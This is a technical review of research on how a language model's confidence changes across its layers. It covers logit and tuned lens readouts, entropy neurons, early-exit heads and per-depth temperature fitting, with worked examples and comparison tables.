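The study tracks which token ranks first, not how much probability it gets, so it supports low early confidence only indirectly. But in one of its checks, the tuned lens gave common tokens about the same probability at early layers as the last layer did, averaged over many passages, even though they ranked first far more often at early layers. Suppose "the" is the next word 5% of the time. An early layer could give it 5% in every passage, while the last layer gives it nearly 100% in one passage out of twenty and almost nothing in the rest. Both average about 5%, but in the early layer "the" may rank first every time with a confidence of only 0.05.

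Gupta and colleagues found that when the model's final prediction was a determiner such as "the", that word first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. Determiners may settle this early because early layers predict words like "the" by default, and that prediction is often right regardless of context.

The depth needed for facts varied with the length of the answer. In the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B, single-token answers first became the top-ranked prediction around layer 15. For three-token answers, such as "New York City", the first token did so around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The first token, which largely determines which fact the model will state, depends most on the later layers.

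### Models trained to reason stay uncertain for longer

Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Using the logit lens, they found that the models' entropy stayed high until deeper layers after this training. They measure entropy in nats, so an entropy of H corresponds to e^H equally likely tokens.

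In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the original model's entropy fell below 2.5 nats (about 12 equally likely tokens) by layer 10. The trained version's entropy stayed above 5 nats (about 148 tokens) until between layers 15 and 20. DeepSeek-Math-7B showed the same pattern with a smaller gap. Meng and colleagues limited their fullest set of comparisons to problems that the trained model solved and the original got wrong, so those curves may overstate the typical difference.

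The original Qwen model gives some support to the idea of early confidence, since it had narrowed its choices a good deal by about a third of its depth. But the model that reasoned better narrowed its choices later, which is the opposite of what we would expect if more capable models generally became confident earlier. This comparison concerns training, not size, so it doesn't directly contradict a trend with size.

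Meng and colleagues then asked whether the same signal separates good answers from bad ones within a single untrained model. For each token, they measured entropy at every fourth layer and recorded the first of these layers where it was at or below 0.25 nats. If no layer qualified, they used the last one. They divided the recorded layer's number by the total number of layers, then averaged over all tokens to get a "collapse depth" D for the whole solution.

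The original Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated 16 solutions to each of 500 maths problems. In the group of solutions with the lowest collapse depth, 17% were correct, compared with 41% in the group with the highest. Collapse depth was a weak signal for individual solutions. When one correct and one incorrect solution were picked at random, the correct one had the greater collapse depth only about 60% of the time.

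Even so, it was useful for breaking ties. Their decoder repeatedly rewrites the end of a solution x and decides whether to keep the new version partly by this score:

S(x) = 4 · log p(x) + 5 · D(x)

Here p(x) is the probability the model assigns to the whole solution. Because D is at most 1, the second term adds at most 5, so it matters mainly when two solutions are about equally probable. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without that term.

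| Test | Probability only | With collapse depth |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 74.8% | 76.7% |
| DeepMind500 (harder maths) | 57.4% | 61.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38.9% | 42.6% |

When Meng and colleagues picked one of 16 finished solutions to each MATH500 problem, choosing by collapse depth alone gave 63.2% accuracy, while choosing by probability gave 68.4%. The full decoder's accuracy on MATH500 fell to 72.8% when it used entropy readings from only layers 1 to 4, which was lower than its accuracy with no depth term. Entropy in the upper layers therefore carried information about answer quality that entropy in the first few layers did not.

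### Right and wrong answers become confident together

A late rise in confidence would be more useful if it differed between correct and incorrect answers. In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) tested whether it does, using 11 multiple-choice datasets and five models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families. They used the tuned lens, kept only the probabilities of the answer letters, and rescaled these to sum to one. They then tracked the probability of the model's final choice across the layers, separately for correct and incorrect answers.

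Both curves rose abruptly at about the same layers. The curve for wrong answers levelled off somewhat lower, but its shape was not clearly different. Kim and colleagues conclude that models commit to an answer at certain layers largely regardless of how uncertain they are, which makes it hard to detect errors from the layer at which confidence rises.

They did find that models settled on wrong answers slightly later than on right ones. For each model and task, they correlated being wrong with the layer at which the model settled on its answer. Of the 85 correlations they list, 81 were positive, but only 27 were above 0.3 and none reached 0.5. In two of the models, the delay was significantly larger on datasets where the model was more accurate. That fits the idea that a model adapts its use of depth better on tasks it does well, although the larger models showed no such trend.

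These curves track the probability of the final answer at each layer, whereas confidence is the probability of whichever letter leads at that layer. Suppose a middle layer gives B a probability of 0.8 and A 0.1, and the last layer gives A 0.6. Confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6, but the curve for the final answer rises from 0.1 to 0.6. Choosing the letter by its rank at the last layer makes the curve tend to rise towards the end. The abruptness of the rise and the match between right and wrong answers are still informative, but the method could miss a confidence peak in the middle of the network.

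### How the last layer can lower confidence

For the second view to be right, the last layer must be able to reduce confidence without making the prediction worse. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains one way this happens, which involves a few neurons in the last layer's feed-forward part. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the residual stream. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2 whose vectors were very long but barely affected any token's logit, and had named them entropy neurons.

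A long vector can have so little direct effect because the output matrix almost ignores some directions in the stream. In GPT-2 Small, the stream has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions contribute almost nothing to the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. They affect the output through the final normalisation, which divides the whole state by its standard deviation. Let v be the part of the state that the output matrix uses, e the part it ignores, and s the standard deviation. Leaving out the learned scale and shift,

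logits ≈ W_U · v / s(v + e)

A larger e makes s larger, so every logit shrinks by the same factor. That has the same effect as raising the temperature.

For example, suppose v has a length of 3 and the logits are 2, 1 and 0. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to v, so the total length becomes 5. The logits shrink by two fifths, to 1.2, 0.6 and 0. The top token's probability drops from 0.67 to 0.54 and entropy rises from 1.20 to 1.43 bits, but the order of the tokens stays the same. In a real model the order can change slightly, because the output matrix does not map the added vector exactly to zero.

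Stolfo and colleagues tested the explanation by fixing each neuron's activation at its average value and measuring the effect on the model's predictions, once normally and once with the normalisation's divisor held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the measurements were about the same. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, holding the divisor constant removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

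Repeated text provides the clearest example of these neurons at work. When a passage of 100 tokens appears twice in a row, GPT-2 Small becomes very confident during the second copy. Stolfo and colleagues stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its average level during the first copy, and entropy in the second copy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been holding confidence down. On ordinary text, it slightly worsened predictions that were already right but prevented large losses on confident errors. In one such error, GPT-2 Small strongly expected "otherapy" after "Mes".

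The same study describes token frequency neurons, which push the output towards or away from how often each token occurs in the language overall. When a model is uncertain, its output moves closer to those frequencies. The last layer can therefore move a prediction back towards the kind of frequency-based default that Gupta and colleagues found in the first layers.

### Whether the last layer lowers confidence overall

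Entropy neurons show that the last layer can lower confidence, but they are only a handful among thousands of neurons. Two of those in GPT-2 Small had the opposite effect, slightly lowering entropy on the repeated passages. Other neurons in the layer may also raise confidence more than the entropy neurons lower it. Supporting the second view therefore requires measuring the layer's total effect.

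*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) provides part of the case for GPT-2 Small. It measures how the feed-forward part of the last layer changes the probability of the next token over 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. It sorts the tokens by how many of seven "consensus" neurons were active, a rough guide to how predictable the text is at that point.

| Active consensus neurons | Number of tokens | Average change in probability |
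|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | +0.187 |
| 2 | 3,051 | +0.045 |
| 4 | 12,617 | +0.014 |
| 5 | 34,155 | −0.004 |
| 7 | 77,950 | −0.020 |

The feed-forward part helps a lot on difficult tokens but slightly lowers the probability on easy ones. Easy tokens are much more common, so the average change over all eight groups is about −0.01. Yet even where all seven neurons were active, the feed-forward part moved 7,674 tokens into first place and only 3,530 out of it. Accuracy therefore improved while the average probability fell, as we would expect from a late correction.

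The evidence is limited, though. It comes from GPT-2 Small, which has only 124 million parameters, and covers half of that model's last layer. The figures also measure the probability the model gives to the next token in the text, which is the same as confidence only when that token ranks first.

Later work on entropy neurons confirms the mechanism but suggests its effect on ordinary text is modest. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that disabling the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium reduced entropy by just over 3% and changed the prediction loss by only 0.1%. Disabling them had no effect in a version of the model retrained to work without layer normalisation, as expected if the neurons act through it.

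*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds the same mechanism beyond single neurons, using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal state into separate features. Some of the features aligned with the ignored directions shifted entropy much more than random directions did, through the normalisation, while others had almost no effect.

Entropy neurons probably do not explain why further training changes a model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that models have nearly the same entropy neurons before and after it. The paper compared the neurons' weights, so the same neurons could still be more or less active after the training. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons help regulate how much a model copies from its prompt when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training.

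Joshi and colleagues found that ECE rises and then falls in the late layers. This would also fit a late correction, although ECE depends on accuracy as well as confidence.

### What each curve averages over

Each of these studies reduces many predictions to one curve or figure, but they average over quite different things.

| Study | Quantity | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Entropy over the whole vocabulary | 32 tokens generated from a blank prompt |
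| Gupta and colleagues | Which token ranks first | Next tokens at random points in Wikipedia |
| Meng and colleagues | Entropy over the whole vocabulary | Tokens in worked solutions |
| Kim and colleagues | Probability of the final answer among the permitted letters | One answer token per question |
| Balogh | Change in the next token's probability | Wikipedia tokens, grouped by predictability |

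The mix of easy and hard tokens can affect whether average confidence appears to peak at the last layer or just before it. Suppose the last layer lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.90 on easy tokens and raises it from 0.40 to 0.50 on hard ones. If 80% of the tokens are easy, average confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.82, which suggests a peak just before the last layer. If only 60% are easy, it rises from 0.73 to 0.74, which suggests a peak at the last layer, even though the model behaves identically in both cases.

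Averaging can also hide how suddenly confidence rises. If confidence rises in a single jump for each token, but at layer 5 for common words and layer 25 for names, the average will rise gradually. A multiple-choice test measures confidence on the same kind of token every time, so the jumps are more likely to occur at similar layers. The abrupt rise that Kim and colleagues report is therefore compatible with the gradual narrowing that Tan, Wang and colleagues found in Qwen.

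On multiple-choice questions, the result also depends on which tokens a study counts. Gupta and colleagues found that the permitted answers usually reach the top ranks in the first half of the network, and that the later layers select one of them. They confirmed this by transplanting internal states from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", into an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they transplanted the state at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did so after a certain depth.

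During the first of these phases, confidence over the whole vocabulary can rise just because probability has shifted toward the answer letters. Confidence over the letters alone excludes that shift and measures only the choice between them. In the middle layers, the whole-vocabulary figure may measure confidence in a word that is not an answer, as it often did in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*.

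## Whether early confidence reflects the model or the way it is read

Two studies can apply the same measure of confidence to the same tokens and get different curves because they decode the layers differently. The model computes a next-token distribution only after its final layer, so the confidence a researcher finds at an earlier layer depends on both the hidden state and the method used to turn it into a distribution.

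### Errors in the logit lens

Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens over others. To measure this bias, they averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, at an earlier layer and at the last layer, and took the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two averages. An unbiased readout would score zero because it would give each token, such as "the", the same average probability as the last layer, even if it were wrong about where the token belongs.

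In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. It made a typical token roughly 16 to 32 times less probable than the last layer did, and shifted that probability to other tokens. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token, the one the model had just read, in more than half the layers. After "The capital of France is", such a readout might give "is" a probability of 0.9, which is no evidence about what comes next. Many models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so the input token can easily score highest while an early state still resembles it.

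Belrose and colleagues traced the errors to several causes. The logit lens treats the layers it skips as if they added nothing, although their average contribution may be far from zero. Different layers also represent the same features in different directions. A few entries of the state can vary enormously at some layers but not at others. In Pythia 12B, two such entries appear at layer 4 and account for most of the state's variation. During the final normalisation, one huge entry can shrink all the others and change the confidence for reasons unrelated to the prediction.

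Changing the readout can reverse a result. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which the model's top answer to each question stopped changing. They expected answers to settle at later layers for questions the model took longer to learn in training. The correlation between learning time and settling layer was positive on all 11 tasks they list with the tuned lens, but negative on two of them with the logit lens. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, it was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

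### How much a trained readout recovers

Kaplan compared several readouts at layer 12 of the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. He counted a readout's top token as acceptable if it fell within the full model's nucleus, the smallest set of most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. If the last layer gives A 0.60, B 0.32 and C 0.08, the nucleus is A and B, so B is acceptable even though A is more probable. The measure is stricter when the full model is more confident, and an acceptable token can still be factually wrong.

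| Map applied before the output matrix | Acceptable tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3–1.4% |
| Rotation | 5–10% |
| Rotation and one overall scale factor | 35–47% |
| Full trained matrix | 61–78% |

The ranges cover different kinds of text. Halfway through the network, the state contained enough information to give an acceptable token most of the time, but the untrained readout recovered almost none of it. For this model, we would learn very little about the middle layers from the untrained readout's confidence curve. The logit lens works better on some other models, including GPT-2, so researchers have to check the size of the error for each model.

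Kaplan also tried a small neural network with three times as many parameters as the matrix. The share of acceptable tokens on new text rose only from 63.8% to 64.5%, while accuracy on the training text reached 95.4%. He concludes that the limit is the information available at that depth, not the form of the readout. That is plausible, but a network that has memorised its training text might do better with more training text.

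Early confidence can reflect something real about the model, since the trained readout produced acceptable tokens more often when it was more confident. On arithmetic problems, 32% of its tokens were acceptable in the least confident tenth and 99% in the most confident tenth. On explanatory prose, the figures were 6% and 92%.

A trained readout is reliable only on text like the text it was trained on. The matrix Kaplan trained on prose gave acceptable tokens 66.3% of the time on prose and 16.5% on code. A matrix trained on all three of his text types did about as well on each type as the matrix trained on that type alone. If a researcher trains a readout on web text and applies it to exam questions, the results may partly reflect the difference between the two kinds of text.

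Two checks suggest that the tuned lens's predictions reflect the model at least partly. Belrose and colleagues identified the directions in the hidden state that most affected the tuned lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then erased each one from the model. Directions with larger effects on the lens also tended to have larger effects on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the lens's training caused the frequent-token predictions they saw in early layers. They retrained the lens with the most frequent token's updates cut by a factor of 1,000, and that token still dominated the early predictions.

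### How the training target shapes confidence

Even a perfect tuned lens would affect the shape of a confidence curve, because it is trained to predict the last layer's distribution. When a state could lead to several final distributions, the lens's best prediction is their average. Suppose the same middle-layer state leads to (0.9, 0.1) half the time and to (0.1, 0.9) the other half, depending on the information later layers add from the context. The best single prediction is (0.5, 0.5), so confidence is 0.5 at the middle layer and 0.9 at the last.

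In general, the ideal tuned lens q_l gives each token its expected last-layer probability, given the state h_l:

q_l(v) = E[ p_L(v) | h_l ]

The largest entry of an average can never exceed the average of the largest entries, so

max q_l(v) ≤ E[ max p_L(v) | h_l ]

An ideal tuned lens therefore cannot be more confident, on average, at an earlier layer than the model is at its last layer, when tested on text like the lens's training text. Real lenses are imperfect and may break this rule. But a tuned-lens confidence curve that is highest at the last layer is partly a product of the method, so it is weak evidence against an earlier peak.

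The tuned lens is especially unsuited to testing whether the last layer corrects overconfidence. If the last layer always lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.90, a tuned lens trained on the layer before it will learn to output 0.90, and the curve won't show the correction. The logit lens would show the drop if its other errors are small so close to the end. They may not be, because Belrose and colleagues found that the way states vary often changes sharply at the final layer.

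Kaplan trains his readouts to reproduce the token the full model chose, which can make an early layer look more confident than the last one even when their predictions contain the same information. Suppose the last layer always gives token A a probability of 0.6 and the decoder always picks the most probable token. An ideal tuned lens would also give A a probability of 0.6, but an ideal readout of Kaplan's kind would give it 1.0.

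### Confident errors under trained readouts

Better readouts do not remove confident early mistakes. Wen and Feng (2026), in *SpecBound*, trained a separate output head for each intermediate layer on 68,000 conversations, leaving the model itself frozen, so that early layers could draft tokens for speculative decoding. They plotted every layer's top token and its confidence while a model wrote a blog post about travelling in Hawaii. Most tokens settled correctly at shallow layers, but for a few harder ones, such as "tropical" and the "H" that begins "Hawaii", these layers put high confidence in wrong tokens.

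Wen and Feng suggest that this happens because ordinary training penalises errors only at the last layer, so shallow layers get no direct pressure to make accurate predictions. Their remedy is to divide the logits at layer l of an L-layer model by a temperature that falls with depth:

T_l = 1 + α(1 − l/L)

The last layer keeps a temperature of 1. The decoder drafts a token at the first layer where the adjusted confidence reaches a threshold. Because the full model's check is exact, the adjustment affects speed but not the final text.

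The main tests used an α of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.55. With that α, the temperature at layer 8 of a 32-layer model is 1.15. If the top token has a probability of 0.58 and one other token has the rest, the adjustment lowers the 0.58 to 0.57 and the top token still passes. If 100 other tokens share the rest equally, the 0.58 falls to 0.42 and the top token fails. The rule therefore mostly blocks top tokens that have many unlikely alternatives, and has much less effect when a layer splits its probability between two candidates.

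The evidence for overconfidence here is thin because it rests on one illustrated example. Wen and Feng also point to tokens that only deep layers predict correctly. Shallow layers get these tokens wrong by definition, so showing overconfidence would require comparing confidence with accuracy over many tokens at each layer. Their speed tests give some indirect support. Speed was best with a small positive α, because too little smoothing let bad drafts through and too much held back good ones. Any overconfidence may also come from the heads, which Wen and Feng trained for 20 passes over the same conversations. Memorisation of the kind Kaplan observed could make a head overconfident on new text.

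Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, studied BERT-large, a 24-layer model that classifies text instead of generating it. The task, QNLI, was to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They attached a classifier to each layer and plotted the probability of the correct class for the first 12 layers. This probability stayed mostly around 0.5 in the first three layers. It was generally higher at layer 4, but about 12% of examples there had a probability above 0.7 on the wrong class. The full model gets 92.0% of QNLI examples right in the same study, so it can make confident errors on at most about 8%.

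The 12% figure alone does not show that layer 4 is badly calibrated. If 60% of examples had a confidence above 0.7 at that layer, and those confidences averaged 0.8, a perfectly calibrated layer would be wrong on a fifth of them, or 12% of all examples. However, a rule that accepts any answer with confidence above 0.7 would accept many wrong answers at layer 4.

The BERT result also casts doubt on Wen and Feng's explanation. Bajpai and Hanawal penalised errors at every exit during training, though they gave later exits more weight, and confident mistakes still appeared. An early layer may lack the information to tell a misleading example from an ordinary one, however it is trained.

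Their own remedy resembles a temperature that varies by layer. They train a small extra component to estimate how reliable a prediction is from the class probabilities and the layer number, then multiply the raw confidence by that estimate. With two classes, one probability determines the other, so the component can only learn how reliable a given confidence is at each layer. Both remedies are based on the assumption that a confidence of 0.8 means something different at layer 4 than at layer 24.

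### The studies side by side

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that the gap between the two highest logits stays at or below 0.3 through about the first 85% of the layers, so the top token is at most 1.35 times as probable as the runner-up. The gap then rises above 4 within three layers, which makes the top token about 55 times as probable, and entropy falls to nearly zero. After post-training, this late jump also accompanied many confident factual errors, including 1,366 in Mistral 7B.

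| Study | Model size | Readout | Early-exit training | Statistic | Tokens measured | Where confidence is highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 1B–13B | Answers drafted at each layer | Yes (LayerSkip) | Model's rating of its own answers | Short factual answers | Sharp peak at layer 8 of 32 in the 7B model |
| Ali and colleagues | 0.1B–9B | Logit lens | No | Entropy | Text from a blank prompt | GPT: near the end; Llama: low entropy at both ends |
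| Tan, Wang and colleagues | Several, including 4B | Untrained, formula without normalisation | No | Entropy | Next tokens | Last layer |
| Tan and colleagues (Latent Exploration Decoding) | 4B–32B | Untrained, normalisation omitted by default | No | Entropy | Reasoning tasks | Last layer |
| *The Alignment Paradox* | 7B–14B | Logits at each layer | No | Entropy and logit gap | Factual answers | Last 15% of layers |
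| Gupta and colleagues | 1.5B–8B | Tuned lens | No | Top-ranked token | Wikipedia text | Not measured; most early guesses change |
| Kim and colleagues | 7B–13B | Tuned lens | No | Probability of the final answer | Answer letters | Abrupt rise, then level |
| Wen and Feng | 7B–13B | Trained head per layer | Heads only | Top-token probability | One blog post | Not established; confident errors in shallow layers |
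| Bajpai and Hanawal | BERT-large | Trained classifier per layer | Yes | Probability of the correct class | Two-way classification | Not established; only the first half plotted |

In the table, only He and colleagues report an early peak, and their readout, training and statistic all differ from those of the others. They describe the early layers of the 7B model as generally low in confidence, apart from the peak at layer 8. An isolated peak is surprising in a next-token prediction, because Belrose and colleagues found that a map trained for one layer usually works on neighbouring layers with little loss, which suggests that states change gradually. Since P(True) rates finished answers, the peak does not contradict the late fall in entropy that others report.

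### Disagreements the differences can explain

The choice between entropy and top-token probability probably explains little. Kaplan used each in turn to select which early tokens to accept, and the share that were acceptable differed by only about two percentage points when he accepted the same number of tokens. Ali and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with Rényi entropy:

H_a = log( Σ p(v)^a ) / (1 − a)

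This approaches ordinary entropy as a approaches 1. Larger values of a give more weight to the most probable tokens, and as a goes to infinity, only the top token's probability counts. The patterns stayed much the same over a wide range of a, including 0.5 and 5.

Normalisation can matter far more. In Kaplan's 0.5-billion-parameter model, the best overall scale factor for the state at layer 12 was 10.4, because states there are much smaller than at the last layer. Without normalisation, shrinking a state to a tenth of its size is like raising the temperature to 10. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, this lowers the top token's probability from 0.67 to 0.37. Confidence measured this way would rise with depth even if the logits at different layers differed only in scale.

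This affects some of the clearest evidence for a late peak. By default, Tan and colleagues apply the final normalisation only to the last layer. When they also applied it to earlier layers, those layers assigned more total probability to the last layer's top candidates. If their entropy curves use the default, part of the sharp fall near the end may come from the growing size of the state. The same caveat applies to Tan, Wang and colleagues' curves.

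Normalisation might also explain why entropy readings conflict in the first layers of Llama models. Scaling a small early state up to full size can produce a sharp distribution, possibly peaked at the input token, while leaving it small produces a flat one. Listing the top tokens in those layers would be a simple way to check.

The choice of tokens explains some of the remaining variation. Ali and colleagues had models continue a story, count its words or find its main idea. A simple classifier given only the entropy curves could tell the tasks apart, scoring about 0.95 to 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Curves from a blank prompt and from maths solutions should therefore differ even for the same model and readout.

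It is still unclear whether the last layer lowers confidence overall. Normalisation errors can exaggerate the final rise, and a tuned lens hides a late correction by design. The most useful measurement would compare a properly normalised logit lens with the actual output over the last few layers, separately for easy and hard tokens.

### Model size and training method

Kaplan's measurements allow a fairly clean comparison of model sizes, because Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B both have 28 layers, neither had early-exit training, and he fitted their readouts in the same way. The table gives the share of tokens on which the readout's confidence exceeded 0.85, and the share of all its top tokens that were acceptable, across seven kinds of text.

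| Layer | Confident, 1.5B | Confident, 7B | Acceptable, 1.5B | Acceptable, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 35.8% | 44.1% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| 14 | 40.9% | 45.5% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| 18 | 46.4% | 49.5% | 69.6% | 63.6% |

The larger model's readout was confident more often at every depth, most clearly at layer 9, which somewhat supports the idea that larger models are confident earlier. But its top tokens were acceptable less often. This may be partly because the 7B model's readout matrix has about 12.8 million entries, compared with 2.4 million for the smaller model, so it can memorise more of its training text and become overconfident. The full 7B model may also be more confident in its predictions, which would shrink the nucleus and make the test stricter. In both models confidence was still rising at layer 18, so these figures are not evidence of an early peak.

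Model family seems to matter at least as much as size. At half depth, Llama 3.1 8B was confident on 54.9% of tokens, compared with 45.5% for the similarly sized Qwen model. At that depth, 68.7% of Llama's top tokens were acceptable. This fits the family patterns in Ali and colleagues' entropy curves.

These comparisons, like Hu and colleagues' earlier one within the Qwen2.5 family, separate the effect of size from that of early-exit training by using models without such training. They do not show how early-exit training affects confidence in larger models, and He and colleagues' LayerSkip models cannot separate that effect from the effect of size. Separating the two would require taking models of several sizes from one family, training a copy of each with the same early-exit recipe, and reading confidence from the originals and copies with the same method.

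## Whether intermediate layers are better calibrated than the last

Studies disagree on whether a model's last layer or a slightly earlier one is best calibrated, often because they measure different things. Researchers can compare a layer's probabilities with how often that layer's top token is right, or with how often the last layer's answer is right. They can also train a classifier to predict whether the model's answer is right from the layer's internal state instead of its token probabilities.

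A study could report any of several numbers as the confidence at an intermediate layer. Suppose the correct answer to a question is A and the last layer chooses A, but layer 24 gives B a probability of 0.6 and A 0.3. The study could report 0.6, the probability of layer 24's own answer, which is wrong, or 0.3, the probability layer 24 gives to the last layer's answer, which is right. It could also train a classifier on layer 24's internal state to estimate the chance that the final answer is right, and report that estimate, which might be 0.8.

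### How well a layer's confidence matches its own accuracy

Joshi and colleagues compared each layer's confidence with its accuracy on about 14,000 four-option MMLU questions. Their main model was Phi-2, whose 32 layers are numbered 0 to 31. They applied the logit lens, including the final normalisation, at the point where the model should give an answer letter. At each layer they computed accuracy, ECE and the maximum calibration error (MCE), which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin.

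Accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until about layer 22, then climbed and levelled off by about layer 26. ECE rose from about layer 25, peaked near layer 28 and then fell until the last layer. Joshi and colleagues call this fall the confidence correction phase.

Because accuracy hardly changed after layer 26, the later changes in ECE must come mainly from changes in confidence. Suppose accuracy is 55% at both layer 28 and layer 31, while average confidence falls from 0.75 to 0.60. If every bin is overconfident, ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.05. The study's plots show this pattern, with average confidence well above accuracy in the overconfident layers and close to it at the end.

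This is good evidence that confidence peaks shortly before the last layer, at least on multiple-choice questions. The evidence comes from a normalised logit lens, so the growing size of the internal state cannot explain the peak. A tuned lens would have hidden it. Joshi and colleagues found the same rise and fall in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, although its sharpness varied by model and subject.

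ECE is not very informative below layer 22, because accuracy there is close to chance and even pure guessing can have an ECE of zero. Among the layers that already answer well, the last was better calibrated than the ones just before it. Joshi and colleagues warn against relying on intermediate layers for decisions because these layers can be highly accurate but poorly calibrated.

The pattern was much less clear on the other four datasets, where accuracy kept improving through the network and could itself have changed the ECE.

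| Dataset | Task | Calibration across layers |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Noisy |
| COPA | Choosing the more plausible cause or effect | Noisy |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Classifying film reviews as positive or negative | Steady improvement, no sharp correction |
| TruthfulQA (two options) | Choosing the true answer over a common misconception | Persistent underconfidence, mainly in earlier layers |

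All of these tasks, like MMLU, have single-letter answers. Joshi and colleagues chose this format because it makes correctness and confidence easy to define, but they list it as a main limitation. Their results do not show whether a layer is well calibrated when the model writes a sentence, where several wordings may be right and each token affects the next.

The logit lens may also cause some of the overconfidence at layer 28, because it leaves out what later layers add, including the effect of entropy neurons. This matters for understanding what the model has computed by layer 28, but it matters less for decoding, because a program that samples from layer 28 with the logit lens gets the overconfident probabilities whatever their cause.

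### A direction that improves calibration in Phi-2

Joshi and colleagues also looked for the change in the residual stream that produces the correction. For each of the last three layers, they took the difference between the state after the layer and the state before it, and scaled this difference to length one. They then averaged the three:

c = (c_29 + c_30 + c_31) / 3, where c_i = (A_i − A_(i−1)) / ‖A_i − A_(i−1)‖

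Here A_i is the state after layer i. They added a small multiple of this "calibration direction" to the state while the model was running:

A_i′ = A_i + η · c, with η > 0

Doing this from about layer 22 upwards lowered both ECE and MCE in Phi-2 without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from MMLU's humanities questions also worked on its other subjects and on TruthfulQA.

When Joshi and colleagues extracted directions from Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B in the same way as from Phi-2, adding them did not consistently improve calibration. The correction phase appeared in all four models, but adding a single vector could reproduce its benefit only in Phi-2.

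Even in Phi-2, the calibration direction might reduce overconfidence simply by making the hidden state longer. Adding almost any vector that points in a different direction from the current state lengthens it, and the final normalisation then shrinks the part that was already there. Comparing the calibration direction with random vectors of the same length would show how much its particular direction matters.

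They also tested whether calibration depends on the directions that entropy neurons write to, which the output matrix scales to almost zero. They removed the weakest 5%, 10% or 15% of the matrix's components. Accuracy hardly changed, and calibration got slightly better in some cases and slightly worse in others. However, removing these components leaves the matching parts of the state in place when the normalisation computes its divisor, so it would not switch off the entropy neurons' main effect. The small changes are therefore weak evidence that these neurons play only a minor role.

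### Fitting a temperature at each depth

Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, measured overconfidence on ordinary text rather than on answer letters. They ran only the first k layers of a model, applied the model's usual final normalisation and output matrix, and scored the predictions against the actual next tokens. For a conventional transformer, this is the same as reading layer k with the logit lens.

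At each depth they then searched for the temperature that made the predictions fit held-out text best:

T = the value that minimises −(1/N) Σ log softmax(z_i / T)[y_i]

Here z_i is the vector of logits at position i, y_i is the token that came next, and N is the number of positions. If the best T is above 1, flattening the distributions improves them, which means the model was overconfident. A best T below 1 indicates underconfidence.

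For example, if three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 come next about 51%, 31% and 19% of the time, the fitted temperature is 2, because dividing the logits by 2 before the softmax gives probabilities that match those frequencies.

For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on general text, the fitted temperature was 1.03 with all 28 layers and 1.91 with only the first four, so the full model was almost perfectly calibrated by this measure and the four-layer version was strongly overconfident. The temperature changed less on mathematical text, where the full model was already somewhat overconfident at 1.12. It also changed with depth in Qwen3-1.7B, a second conventional model, but that model's full-depth temperature on general text was 1.29, so Dau and colleagues treat it as secondary evidence.

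A single temperature corrects only one kind of error. It cannot, for example, fix a readout that consistently favours certain tokens, so Dau and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on total miscalibration.

They also studied a recurrent-depth model, which applies the same small group of layers several times. Their model, Sona, has 543 million parameters. It runs 16 ordinary layers, then applies one block of layers four times and a second block four times. During training, it always completed all eight applications.

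On mathematical text, Sona's fitted temperature was 1.47 after one application, 1.44 after two, 1.44 after four, and 1.02 after all eight. It improved little over the first four applications, then fell to about 1 at the depth used in training. On non-mathematical text, it likewise fell from 1.58 after four applications to 1.00 after eight. The fall may be less abrupt than it looks, because Dau and colleagues took no measurements between four and eight applications, and the second block only starts at the fifth.

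Their explanation is that the output stage learns to handle only the states it receives in training. To test this, they trained copies of Sona for another 1,000 steps, changing only the number of block applications per step.

| Further training | Fitted temperature after 1 application | After all 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.470 | 1.017 |
| Always 8 applications | 1.426 | 1.030 |
| Random number of repeats within each block | 1.406 | 1.028 |
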